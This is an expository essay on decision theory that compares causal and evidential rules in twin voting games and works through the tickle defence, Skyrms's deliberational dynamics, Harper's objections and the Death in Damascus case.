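The most direct source for the estimate is the twin's own record. If she voted yes in three of twenty earlier votes where both votes were needed, 0.15 is a reasonable starting point. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine a digital assistant that predicts its owner's choices in this way, from his purchases, restaurant bookings and "likes". The method works only if the earlier choices resemble the present one in the ways that mattered to the person making them. Twenty votes against strangers may be a poor guide to how the twin will vote once she knows that the other voter reasons as she does. If the twin has no record, the agent can use her own past votes instead. They are ordinary evidence about how people like her behave, and her present vote cannot change them.

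Base rates, the proportions of similar agents who vote each way, are useful when nobody has a record of either twin. Deciding who counts as similar is difficult. People in general, people who have studied decision theory and people who know they face a twin may vote yes at different rates. The last group fits the case best, but there may be very few examples.

The other agent's payoffs can also help predict her vote. If the twin is selfish and follows the causal rule, her payoffs in the costly-favour vote show that she will vote no. In the both-needed vote, they show only that she will vote yes if *her* estimate is above 2/7, and that estimate is about the agent who is trying to predict her. Sugden (1991) asks whether game theory's idea of rational play is coherent, since it requires a player to treat an opponent's acts like states of nature, such as the weather, while also recognising that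 the opponent is rational in the same sense as she is. Unlike the weather, the opponent is estimating what the player will do.

Emulation means predicting another agent by working through her calculation. It requires her starting information and her method, and if she is a close twin, the predictor can supply the method from her own case. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes one way emulation can fail. Researchers plan to show a man called Bob a machine's prediction of what he will do next, and Bob is determined to do the opposite. Either the prediction will be wrong or Bob will not defy it. The same puzzle arises if Bob is good at predicting himself and inclined to defy his own predictions.

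In the one-suffices vote, an agent has a reason to behave like Bob without being stubborn. If she emulates her twin and predicts a yes vote, she does better by voting no. But if her twin reasons the same way, her twin will also vote no, and the prediction will be wrong. In the both-needed vote, each agent votes the way she predicts her twin will vote, so a prediction of either yes or no would come true, and the calculation does not favour one over the other.

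The last source is her own inclination, the option she leans towards before she acts. Scott Buresh used his to guess how many of the other players in Hofstadter's game would cooperate. An inclination is good evidence only if it comes from something the twin shares and the twin's matching inclination lasts until the twin votes. If the agent leans towards yes because she is in a good mood that morning, her inclination is no evidence about someone in another room. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If her inclination comes from her training, and she has already used the base rate for people with that training, the inclination adds less evidence than it would on its own.

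### Inclinations and acts

A causal agent can learn from her own inclination much of what an evidential agent learns from the act itself. Suppose the credences in the table arise because training gives both agents inclinations that usually agree. Each agent nearly always votes as she is inclined, and her rare slips are independent of the other agent. The votes are then correlated only through the inclinations, so once someone knows how an agent is inclined, learning how she votes gives no further evidence about her twin.

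Before the agent notices any inclination, her estimate is 0.2. If she notices she leans yes, she should raise it to about 0.9. Voting yes is then worth 8.6 on the *causal* rule, so she should vote yes. If she notices she leans no, her estimate falls to 0.02 divided by 0.80, or 0.025, and voting yes is worth −3.65.

Conditioning on an inclination differs from conditioning on an act because the agent already has the inclination when she compares her options. If she leans yes, she does so whichever way she then votes, so she uses 0.9 to evaluate both votes. An evidential agent who conditions on her act uses 0.9 to evaluate yes and 0.025 to evaluate no. This difference doesn't change the result in the both-needed vote, where a no vote is worth 0 whatever the twin does, but it does in the costly-favour vote. There, a causal agent who leans yes values yes at 0.8 and no at 1.8, so she votes no despite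 her inclination. An evidential agent who considers only the act also values yes at 0.8 but values no at 0.05, so she votes yes.

A stricter causal agent might settle on 0.2 at the start and never revise it. She would then vote no in the both-needed vote even if she felt strongly inclined to vote yes. The causal rule requires her to use the same estimate for every option, but it doesn't require her to ignore evidence that arrives before she chooses. According to Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, holds that a fully rational decision has to use all the available information. Another causal theorist, Brad Armendt, allows an agent to stop deliberating early if continuing would be too burdensome. Keeping the initial estimate may also be sensible for someone who cannot tell whether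 her inclinations are related to her twin's.

A fairly weak inclination can be enough. Suppose the agent's credence that she will vote yes moves from 0.2 to some other value x, while her credences about her twin given each of her own votes stay the same. Updating in this way is called Jeffrey conditioning, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Her new estimate is:

p = 0.9x + 0.025(1 − x)

This is above 2/7 when x is above about 0.3. She should therefore vote yes if she thinks the chance that she will is above about 30%. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses the term "decision dependence" for an effect that arises when an agent combines Jeffrey conditioning with the causal formula.

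But an agent who calculates before noticing any inclination will start from 0.2, find that voting yes is worth −1.2, and begin to lean no. If she takes that lean as evidence about her twin, her estimate falls and voting no looks even better. So the same agent, with the same table, might vote yes if she notices a spontaneous inclination first and no if she calculates first. Both routes seem reasonable, and the causal rule does not determine which one she should follow.

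In the one-suffices vote, leaning towards either option gives her a reason to choose the other. If she leans yes and raises p to 0.9, voting no is worth 9 and voting yes only 6. If she then leans no, p falls to 0.025 and voting no is worth only 0.25, so voting yes is better again. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the best-known case of this kind, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose, so the more the man leans towards one city, the better the other looks.

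Jeffrey proposed that in such cases an agent should choose a *ratifiable* option, meaning one that is still best on the assumption that she has finally decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, states the condition in terms of expected utility given that the act is carried out. With the credences in the table, the test gives a definite answer only in the costly-favour vote, where only voting no is ratifiable and the estimate did not matter. Both options are ratifiable in the both-needed vote, and neither is in the one-suffices vote.

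It can also fail in a prisoner's dilemma. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) discusses Bas van Fraassen's variant, in which anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out her decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Her act is then further evidence about her partner even after she knows her own decision. If she has decided to confess, the news that she has somehow stayed silent suggests that her partner has too. Staying silent passes the test and confessing does not, though Jeffrey was sure that confessing was right. Sobel finds the case far-fetched, since the usual reasons for failing to carry out a decision, such as a stroke, would be unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. But the case shows that the earlier calculation assumed the twins' slips were unrelated. If their slips match, a twin's inclination does not account for all of the correlation between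 their acts.

### The tickle defence

In the 1980s, Jeffrey and Ellery Eells used the idea of an informative inclination to defend *evidential* decision theory. They accepted that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and argued that she would do so under the evidential rule if she knew herself well enough.

The defence is named after an imagined physical sign. In Huttegger's example, an agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. The tickle *screens off* her act from the prediction, meaning that, given the tickle, the probability of the million is the same whichever act she chooses, so she might as well take both boxes.

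The smoking example works the same way. Someone who feels a desire to smoke already has the evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence. The evidential rule then permits her to smoke.

Eells argued that a rational agent needs no literal tickle, because she has a *metatickle*, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He thought a common cause could influence her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make that choice seem best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she therefore already has any evidence that her act could provide. Jeffrey placed this knowledge at the end of deliberation. He wrote that a prisoner who knows what she has decided knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting.

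If this is right, the two theories agree about the costly-favour vote. An agent who knows that she leans yes is 90% confident that her twin votes yes, and would still be if she voted no. Voting yes then has an evidential value of 0.8 and voting no has one of 1.8, the same as under the causal rule.

Paul Horwich objected that knowing one's beliefs and desires may not be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an agent may not know *how* her beliefs and desires produce her choice, and may doubt that she chooses by maximising expected utility. Her act can then reveal something about how she makes decisions, and so about a twin who decides the same way. Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that we should compare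 the two theories at their best, since causal decision theory also makes demands that ordinary people can't fully meet. This is fair as a way to compare theories, but it doesn't help a twin whose self-knowledge is poor.

In his main objection, Sobel grants everything Eells said about self-knowledge. In his example, a woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a signal on the screen, too quickly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. She is so suggestible that she expects to go for popcorn only if the signal influences her. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none.

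She is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, so Sobel thinks she should obviously stay in her seat. But the evidential rule favours going, because going would be such good news. As she takes account of her growing inclination to go, she becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. She ends up nearly sure that there is popcorn whether or not she goes. Her act is then no longer evidence of whether there is popcorn, as Eells said, but she is going to the counter when there is none. Neither option dominates the other, so removing the correlation does not ensure that she makes the right choice.

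The both-needed vote has the same structure. An evidential agent initially values yes at 8.6, so she leans yes. She ends up about 90% confident that her twin votes yes, whichever way she votes. A strict causal agent with the same table votes no.

Whether the evidential agent has made the same mistake as the woman in the cinema depends on what the inclination is evidence of. The woman's inclination came from a calculation, not from a signal on the screen, so if she realises this, she has no reason to treat it as a sign that there is popcorn. A twin's inclination can be evidence even if it came from a calculation, because the other twin may well have done the same calculation. Sobel mentions that the cinema could have a manager who reliably predicts how much popcorn people will want and stocks accordingly. In that version, which is closer to the twins' case, it is much less obvious that the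 woman should stay in her seat.

### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Even in Newcomb's problem, where one option does dominate, an evidential agent may not reach the endpoint of deliberation that Eells and Jeffrey described. Brian Skyrms found the obstacle in the 1980s, and Huttegger's paper is an attempt to remove it.

Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual change in the agent's confidence about what she will do. She becomes more confident that she will choose an option as long as its evidential value is higher than the alternative's. He also assumed that her act becomes less informative as she becomes surer of it, and gives her no new information once she is certain.

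The costly-favour vote illustrates the result. Let the gap be the probability that the twin votes yes given that the agent does, minus the probability that the twin votes yes given that the agent votes no. The evidential rule favours yes when the gap is above 1/2. Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the agent's confidence that she will vote yes, so that it is 0.8 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain. The gap is then above 1/2 when x is between about 0.19 and 0.81. An agent who starts undecided becomes more confident of voting yes until she reaches 0.81, where the options have equal value. If her confidence rises any further, no becomes the better option and her confidence falls back. She stays there, leaning yes but, in Skyrms's phrase about Newcomb's problem, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of voting no only if she starts below 0.19.

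Huttegger asks why an agent should stop deliberating just because her options have equal value. Her act is still evidence about the other agent at that point, so she may have more to learn about her own attitudes. In his model, the gap shrinks as she deliberates, however confident she is about her choice. It keeps shrinking at 0.81, so voting no becomes better and her confidence in voting yes falls to zero. He shows that in Newcomb's problem an evidential agent may at first move towards taking one box, but from almost any starting point she becomes certain that she will take both.

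The model assumes that deliberation can uncover all the evidence an act would provide, but Huttegger accepts that it sometimes cannot. Deliberation may cycle without settling, or the predictor may know something about how the agent makes decisions that she cannot discover herself. Huttegger says an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice comes only from her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. Someone who thinks her act would still be evidence after she has learned all she can about her attitudes must believe that something else influences her. In that case, the theories can still disagree about what she should do. They can also agree while some gap remains, since in the costly-favour vote the gap only has to fall below 1/2.

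People who resemble each other may often lack integrity in this sense. Two siblings, for example, might share habits that affect their votes but that neither has noticed. A causal agent in this position will still vote no in the costly-favour vote, but Huttegger remarks that she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons, since she too believes that hidden influences affect her choice. Sobel made a similar complaint about evidential decision theory in 1994, arguing that even when a tickle leads it to the right answer, it does not get there for the right reasons.

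Huttegger's result is also less useful for the both-needed vote. The agent's credence that her twin votes yes starts at 0.9 given that she votes yes and 0.025 given that she votes no, and his general conditions require only that these two credences converge. If they meet above 2/7, she should vote yes under both theories, and if they meet below it, she should vote no under both. She therefore needs a further assumption about where they will meet to know how to vote.

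### Can an agent predict her own vote?

All these methods allow an agent to have a credence about her own vote while she decides how to vote. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, thought she should not have one. He summed up his view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong version of the claim in its title. On the weak version, an agent who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, and on the strong version, she should not assign them any probabilities.

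Levi's argument for the strong version concerns bets. Suppose an agent prefers voting yes to voting no, and someone offers her a bet that pays 100 if she votes yes. She can accept the bet and vote yes, so it is worth up to 100 to her. If the price she would pay measures her credence, she must be certain that she will vote yes. Voting no is then not a serious possibility for her, so by the weak version it is not an option. The same argument excludes every option that she thinks inferior, which leaves a theory of choice with no inferior options to rule out. Levi allowed that an agent could consistently have credences about her own acts if she never used them to set betting prices or calculate expected values, but he thought they would be useless in deliberation.

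His view limits which credences in the table an agent can hold together. Suppose her credence that her twin will vote yes is 0.2 overall, 0.9 given that she votes yes, and 0.025 given that she votes no. Then her credence that she will vote yes has to be 0.2. An agent who follows Levi can therefore have either the overall estimate or the two conditional ones, but not both. Levi made a similar point about Newcomb's problem and concluded that it is not a proper decision problem. He thought that evidential and causal decision theory both had a problem so far as they conflicted with each other.

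He also thought his view threatened the work of the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1987 that rational players with shared initial probabilities would reach a *correlated equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each player receives a private signal recommending an option and has no reason to choose differently, given what she can infer from the signal about the others. The table is a correlated equilibrium of the both-needed vote if each agent treats her inclination as the signal, because each then does best by voting the way she leans. But the initial probabilities cover each player's own acts, and Levi would not allow a player to assign probabilities to those once she is deliberating.

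Joyce's first reply is that causal decision theory does not need probabilities for the agent's own acts, because its formula uses her credences about things she can't influence and leaves out her credence in her own act. He agrees that it would be absurd to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". In the both-needed vote, however, her credence about her own act can affect her decision indirectly by changing her estimate of her twin's vote. The result can look much the same as if she were treating the likelihood of her act as a reason for it, though she is not.

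He also thinks that agents may have these credences even though bets are a poor way to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such bets to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is put in. Offering someone money to vote yes changes how likely she is to vote yes, so the price she will pay doesn't reveal what she believed beforehand. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also holds that someone choosing between red and white wine can rationally have probabilities for what she will choose.

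Joyce makes the more ambitious claim that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own decision. As an option comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her belief that she is deciding to vote yes helps to make itself true, so her growing confidence is evidence for it. With most other beliefs, becoming more confident in this way would be wishful thinking. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that an agent can thus create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between her acts and the state of the world. A free agent therefore need not match her beliefs about her present choice to her past record.

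Liu and Price think that Levi and Joyce disagree mainly about words. They trace Levi's side to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in the 1920s that what we will do is not an "intellectual problem" while we are deciding it. On Ramsey's view, an agent forms an intention first and can then have a belief about what she will do. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. Both views allow an agent to set aside evidence about what she is likely to choose, such as the digital assistant's forecast.

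If nine in ten people with her training vote no, she may disregard that figure when predicting her own vote, because that vote is up to her. The figure is still evidence about her twin's vote, which is not up to her. Deciding to vote yes settles her own vote but has no effect on her twin's. If her decision also makes her more confident that her twin will vote yes, she needs a reason to think that her twin's deliberation has gone the same way, and her twin needs the same reason to think so about her.

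## Models of two agents who predict each other

In the one-suffices vote, an agent who predicts that her twin will vote yes should vote no. If her twin reasons the same way, the twin will also vote no, making her prediction wrong. If both agents then predict no instead, both should vote yes, so their new predictions are also wrong and correcting them leads back to predicting yes.

This regress rules out certainty about how the other agent will vote, and it leaves only one stable shared estimate of p, the probability that she will vote yes. If p is above 0.6, both agents should vote no, and if it is below 0.6, both should vote yes. At exactly 0.6, the options are equally good, so neither agent has a reason to change her mind. But an indifferent agent has no particular reason to be 60% likely to vote yes, and it isn't obvious how the two would arrive at that figure.

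The economist Oskar Morgenstern described a regress of this kind in 1928, using the story in which Sherlock Holmes flees London by train with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off early at Canterbury. If he expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train. Moriarty can work that out too, and the regress continues, so each man can rely less on his own conclusion the more he knows about the other's reasoning.

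The other two votes do not produce a circle. In the vote where both are needed, however, either of two predictions would come true if the agents made it, so they still need a way to settle on one.

### Adjusting a little at a time

Skyrms (1990) developed the best-known model of how two agents might reach an estimate of each other, in a book called *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. The agents change their minds gradually, as in his work on the tickle defence, but now each of them is also following the other's deliberation. The model has four steps:

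1. Each agent starts in a *state of indecision*, which gives a probability to each of her options. These probabilities are the best estimate of what she would do if she had to stop deliberating now. Both agents know both starting states.
2. Each agent calculates the expected utility of her options, using the other's state of indecision as her estimate p. She also calculates the expected utility of her *status quo*, which is the average for her options, weighted by the probabilities she currently gives them.
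3. Each agent shifts some probability towards options that are better than her status quo.
4. Each agent works through the other's calculation to find the other's new state of indecision, and uses that as her new estimate. This is emulation. They then return to step 2.

*Models of Strategic Reasoning* (Pacuit 2012) gives Skyrms's reason for an agent to keep deliberating after her first calculation instead of immediately choosing the option that looks better. If she thinks another round might give her information that would change her decision, she should wait for it, provided that she loses nothing by thinking longer.

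The third step needs a rule for how far to move. One that Skyrms used is the Darwin rule:

new P(X) = P(X) × U(X) / U(status quo)

An option worth 20% more than the status quo becomes 20% more probable. Skyrms took the rule from evolutionary game theory, where a type of animal that does better than average becomes more common in the next generation. The rule doesn't work with negative payoffs, so in the both-needed vote we add 4 to every payoff. This leaves the difference between the options unchanged, but adding a larger number would make the agents change their probabilities more slowly.

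### Running the model

Suppose both agents in the both-needed vote start with a probability of 0.4 of voting yes. After the addition, voting yes is worth 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 and voting no is worth 4. The status quo is worth 0.4 × 5.6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.64, so the new probability of voting yes is 0.4 × 5.6 / 4.64, or 0.483. Each agent knows that the other has done the same calculation, so each raises her estimate of the other's probability of voting yes to 0.483 and calculates again. The table also shows what happens if they both start at 0.2.

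| Round | Both start at 0.4 | Both start at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.901 | 0.002 |

One pair is moving toward a payoff of 10 each and the other toward nothing. The threshold from the causal calculation, 2/7, separates the two outcomes. Agents who both start at exactly 2/7 will stay there, but if both shift even slightly in the same direction, they will keep moving away from it.

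In the one-suffices vote, a shared start of 0.5 rises to 0.545, then 0.569, then 0.582, and approaches 0.6. The agents have reached the one estimate that survives the regress without ever being certain of anything. But if one starts at 0.50 and the other at 0.55, and both know this, they move apart:

| Round | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
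| 5 | 0.453 | 0.735 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.985 |

At first, both agents become more likely to vote yes. Once the second agent's probability of voting yes passes 0.6, the first agent does better by leaving the vote to her, which gives the second agent more reason to vote yes. In the end only the second agent votes. She gets 6 and the first agent gets 10.

Being exactly alike is therefore a disadvantage here. Two agents at 0.6 who choose independently can each expect 6, but they risk a result in which nobody votes. Agents who differ slightly avoid that risk, and neither gets less than 6, but they have to know about the difference. If each believed that the other had started where she did, both would move towards 0.6.

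In the costly-favour vote, emulation doesn't help the twins cooperate. With 1 added to each payoff, if both twins start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, that probability falls to 0.853, then 0.785, and eventually to zero.

The size of the adjustments also matters. Skyrms studied a second rule, based on a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Call the amount by which an option beats the status quo its gain, and count the gain as zero if the option does no better. The rule is then:

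new P(X) = (k × P(X) + gain of X) / (k + sum of all gains)

The number k measures the agent's caution, with a higher k meaning smaller steps. In the one-suffices vote, with a shared start of 0.5, agents whose k is 10 move to 0.524 and then gradually towards 0.6. If k is 1, they move to 0.667, 0.462, 0.692 and 0.423, and never settle. Agents who react too strongly to each calculation return to the regress they were trying to escape. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this but will settle if the agent's adjustments shrink suitably over time.

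### Where deliberation stops

Skyrms proved that in this model the agents stop changing their minds exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. The both-needed vote has three Nash equilibria: both agents vote yes, both vote no, or each votes yes with probability 2/7. The one-suffices vote also has three: only the first agent votes yes, only the second does, or each votes yes with probability 0.6.

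As Pacuit states it, the result requires the agents to agree about the starting probabilities and update by emulation. Their rules must raise the probability of an option only if it is better than the status quo, and must raise the total probability of all the better options. The Darwin rule fails this last requirement when a better option has a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Two agents using this rule who began certain that they would vote yes in the costly-favour vote would never reconsider, so every option must start with a probability above zero.

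All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on. Suppose both agents in the both-needed vote start with a 0.4 probability of voting yes, but one thinks the other started at 0.2. The mistaken agent's probability will fall to 0.318 in the first round, while the other agent expects it to rise to 0.483. Each now has a wrong estimate of the other and will use it in the next round's calculation.

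Arntzenius, in *No Regrets*, adds the assumption that the agents' shared starting probabilities treat their acts as uncorrelated. He points out that it then makes no difference whether the agents follow causal or evidential decision theory, because neither agent's act is evidence about the other's. So an agent who emulates her twin perfectly, but gives each of them a 0.5 probability of voting yes, must think their votes are no more likely to match than two coin tosses. That may be right for two strangers who have the same information and are equally good at calculating, but it leaves out the correlation that makes twins a hard case.

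Economists also have a more direct way to reach Nash equilibrium. According to *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger assume that each player knows which strategies the others will choose. If all the players are also rational, each will choose a best reply to the others' strategies, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. But this assumption doesn't help an agent who is still trying to work out what her twin will choose.

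### Harper's objections

William Harper, who had helped to found causal decision theory with Gibbard, welcomed Skyrms's project but found two problems with it. His first objection, in *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993), is that the model takes the agents' starting probabilities as given, although they can determine the result. In the both-needed vote, these probabilities determine whether the agents get 10 each or nothing. If a starting probability of 0.2 is unreasonable, the model doesn't explain why.

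His own example is a game in which the first player can stop at once, go left, or go right. If she does not stop, the second player must say "left" or "right" without seeing which way she went. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second says "left" | Second says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| **First stops** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| **First goes left** | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
| **First goes right** | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

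Suppose the players start by giving their options equal probabilities. Stopping is then worth 0.6 to the first player, while going left and going right are each worth 0.5. Under the Darwin rule, the probability of stopping rises from 1/3 to 0.375, and the probabilities of left and right each fall to 0.3125. Left and right remain equally likely, so the second player has no reason to favour either answer and stays undecided. The first player eventually becomes certain that she will stop.

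This is a Nash equilibrium, but Harper argues that rational players would both choose left instead. Going right makes no sense for the first player, because a second player who expected it would say "right" and leave her with 0.2. So if she passes up the 0.6 from stopping, the second player should conclude that she went left, and say "left". The first player can work this out, so she should go left and get 1.

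The players in Skyrms's model miss this because they never ask what a move would reveal about the reasons for it. They could reach Harper's solution if they started out believing that left was more likely than right. But to justify that starting belief, they would have to reason about the game before assigning any probabilities, as game theorists traditionally did.

Skyrms later found a partial remedy. He proved that, under a different way of updating, players who start with every option open can end up only at Nash equilibria, and never settle on an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Harper uses these results to rule options out. No equilibrium includes going right, so the players can ignore it. Saying "left" is then at least as good for the second player as saying "right", and sometimes better, which leaves the solution Harper prefers. But the method doesn't settle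 the both-needed vote, where two yes votes and two no votes both pass these tests.

*Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* also describes John Harsanyi's tracing procedure, which follows a path through a series of related games, each with a single equilibrium, to one equilibrium of the original game. The path starts from the players' initial beliefs about each other, so a theorist who uses the procedure still has to explain where those beliefs come from.

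Harper's second objection is about the feedback. An agent becomes more confident that she will vote yes, and her estimate of the other agent changes. Jeffrey conditioning, which keeps her credences *given* each of her own votes the same, seems to be the natural rule for a change like this. Take the agent in the one-suffices vote who started at 0.50. In the first round, her probability of voting yes rises to 0.522 and her estimate of the other agent rises from 0.55 to 0.595. Let a be her credence that the other agent votes yes given that she does, and b the same credence given that she votes no. Then:

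0.55 = 0.5a + 0.5b

0.595 = 0.522a + 0.478b

The solution makes a about 1.6 and b about −0.5, which is impossible because a credence must lie between 0 and 1. Harper found the same problem in his own example, where one of the credences would have to be 1.2. The agents are learning from each other's calculations, and how much they learn has no fixed relation to how much their own plans change.

Exact twins who start from the same point do not have this problem. Their two probabilities always move together, which fits Jeffrey's rule if a is 1 and b is 0. But an agent with those credences is certain that the votes will match, and Skyrms's result requires her to treat the votes as uncorrelated. So she can interpret emulation as ordinary learning about her twin or rely on the proof that it leads to a Nash equilibrium, but she can't consistently do both.

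Skyrms knew that the learning was unusual, since it comes from calculation and not from observation. Pacuit explains that the agents cannot update by Bayes' theorem because they have not assigned probabilities in advance to what their calculations would show. Skyrms replied that an agent's beliefs can change coherently even if we treat the learning process as a black box. Harper suggests that an agent in the model treats her new probabilities as a single plan to randomise, not as new beliefs about which option she will choose.

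In Skyrms's later work, agents learn more as a statistician would. In each round, an agent works out which option is best for the other and counts it as though she had seen the other choose it. If yes has been best in n of N rounds, she sets her estimate of the probability that the other will choose yes to (n + 1) / (N + 2). Suppose the twins in the one-suffices vote start at 0.5. Yes is best in the first round, so the estimate rises to 2/3. No is best in the second, so it falls back to 1/2, and yes is best in the third, so it rises to 3/5. At 0.6 the options tie. Skyrms divides a tied round between them in proportion to their current probabilities, so the estimate stays at 0.6.

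This version also suggests that the 0.6 might be each agent's estimate of the other's choice, so that neither has to randomise. But Harper's first objection still applies to the new rule. When he applied the rule to his game with equal starting probabilities, the players went straight to the same bad equilibrium.

### Death in Damascus

An agent can face the regress alone if someone else has already predicted her choice. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to the literature in 1978. Death meets a man in Damascus, looks surprised, and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

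To turn this into a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book. Someone filled it in weeks ago using very reliable predictions, and the man will die only if it lists the city he is in. He cannot affect the entry, but whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer.

Let x be his confidence that he will go to Aleppo, and suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time. His credence that the book lists Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). When x is 1/2, this credence is also 1/2, so neither city looks safer. If he adjusts his confidence gradually, it will settle at 1/2.

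The two options can be equally good without being equally likely. Suppose survival is worth 10 and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1. The cities are equally good when his credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.45, which requires a credence of about 0.44 that he will go there. At that point he is more likely to stay than to go, although he sees no advantage in staying.

Neither staying nor going is ratifiable, and the same is true of both options in the one-suffices vote. Suppose an agent knows that she will choose the option with the highest expected utility once she has finished deliberating, and knows how she would break a tie. Skyrms proves that she must then be certain of choosing a ratifiable option. If no option is ratifiable, she cannot know both things.

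In his example, a "mean demon" always predicts the agent's choice correctly, and she loses 50 if she chooses the first option and 100 if she chooses the second. She would lose nothing if she could surprise him. If she doesn't know how she would break a tie, she can consistently expect to maximise expected utility, but only if she is exactly 2/3 confident that she will choose the first option. For twins in the one-suffices vote who are certain to match, the corresponding confidence is 0.6. A twin who is certain that she will follow the causal rule, and also knows how she breaks ties, has inconsistent beliefs.

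Randomising can provide a ratifiable option. If the man in Damascus decides to toss a fair coin, and the predictor can foresee that decision but not the result, he has no reason to regret the decision. The twins could each roll a ten-sided die and vote yes if it lands on any of six chosen faces. Each twin's decision to do this is evidence that the other will do the same, which makes p equal to 0.6, so no other option has a higher expected utility for her. But Armendt warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. In Paul Weirich's version, Death will know if the man randomises and will then find him wherever he is.

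*The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* connects these cases to a general principle about rational choice. Suppose an agent's choice has no influence on whether some claim is true, and her two options are equally good if it is false. According to the principle, she should then compare them as she would if she knew the claim was true. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle, which leads to instability given some minimal assumptions. So a causal theorist who wants to avoid this instability may have to give up a principle that looks quite plausible.

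### When should she stop deliberating?

Three causal theorists have used Skyrms's work to say what the man in Damascus should do. They largely agree about where deliberation leads, but disagree about whether he has to reach that point before he acts.

Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. The man can foresee regretting either staying or going, so Arntzenius redefines a decision as a set of credences about what one will do. He holds that a rational agent has credences that her own deliberation would not change. In the original story, the man should be 50% confident that he will stay. Decision theory then evaluates his credences but does not determine which city is the rational choice. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least". He prefers it to treating the decision as a plan to randomise, because people rarely have a suitable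 randomising device, and having one would give them infinitely many new options.

He also thinks that an ideally rational agent would have these credences from the start, and that if several sets were stable, she would have the one with the highest expected utility. This is one answer to Harper's question about starting points. In the both-needed vote, the agent's estimate is 0.9 if she is certain of voting yes and 0.025 if she is certain of voting no. Both states are stable, with expected utilities of 8.6 and 0, so on this view she should be certain of voting yes. But that state is better partly because it includes a higher credence that her twin votes yes. Since she has no influence over her twin, adopting this credence for its higher expected utility looks like wishful thinking.

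Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases, proposals like Arntzenius's depend on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. As Armendt describes it, Joyce's view requires an agent to use all the available information, including what she learns by deliberating. If she loses nothing by deliberating, she should continue until her credences stop changing, because until then she keeps gaining information. The remaining options will be equally good and she can pick any of them, even though she may regret it.

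Armendt thinks that causal decision theory needs no extra requirement. It identifies the best option given the agent's current beliefs, and its recommendation is correct at every stage of deliberation, even though it changes. If she stops early, she should do whatever looks best then. Because the stable credences can be hard to calculate, he suggests that anyone who can see that deliberation would end in a tie take a shortcut and "just pick".

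His view also provides a reply to a well-known objection by Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot and thinks she probably won't shoot. But she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them attempt murder and miss. Her initial beliefs imply that she would probably hit him, so the causal rule favours shooting. Egan finds shooting irrational, because if she shoots, she should expect to miss.

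Armendt replies that Egan is applying the advice for Mary's initial beliefs to beliefs she acquires later. Once she expects to shoot, she should think she has the lesion, and under the causal rule she should then not shoot. If she then expects not to shoot, she has reason to think she doesn't have the lesion, so shooting looks better again. Egan's intuition depends on stopping after one step, and he gives no reason to stop there. This seems right as a defence of the theory's consistency, though someone who wants to know what to do may not find it very satisfying.

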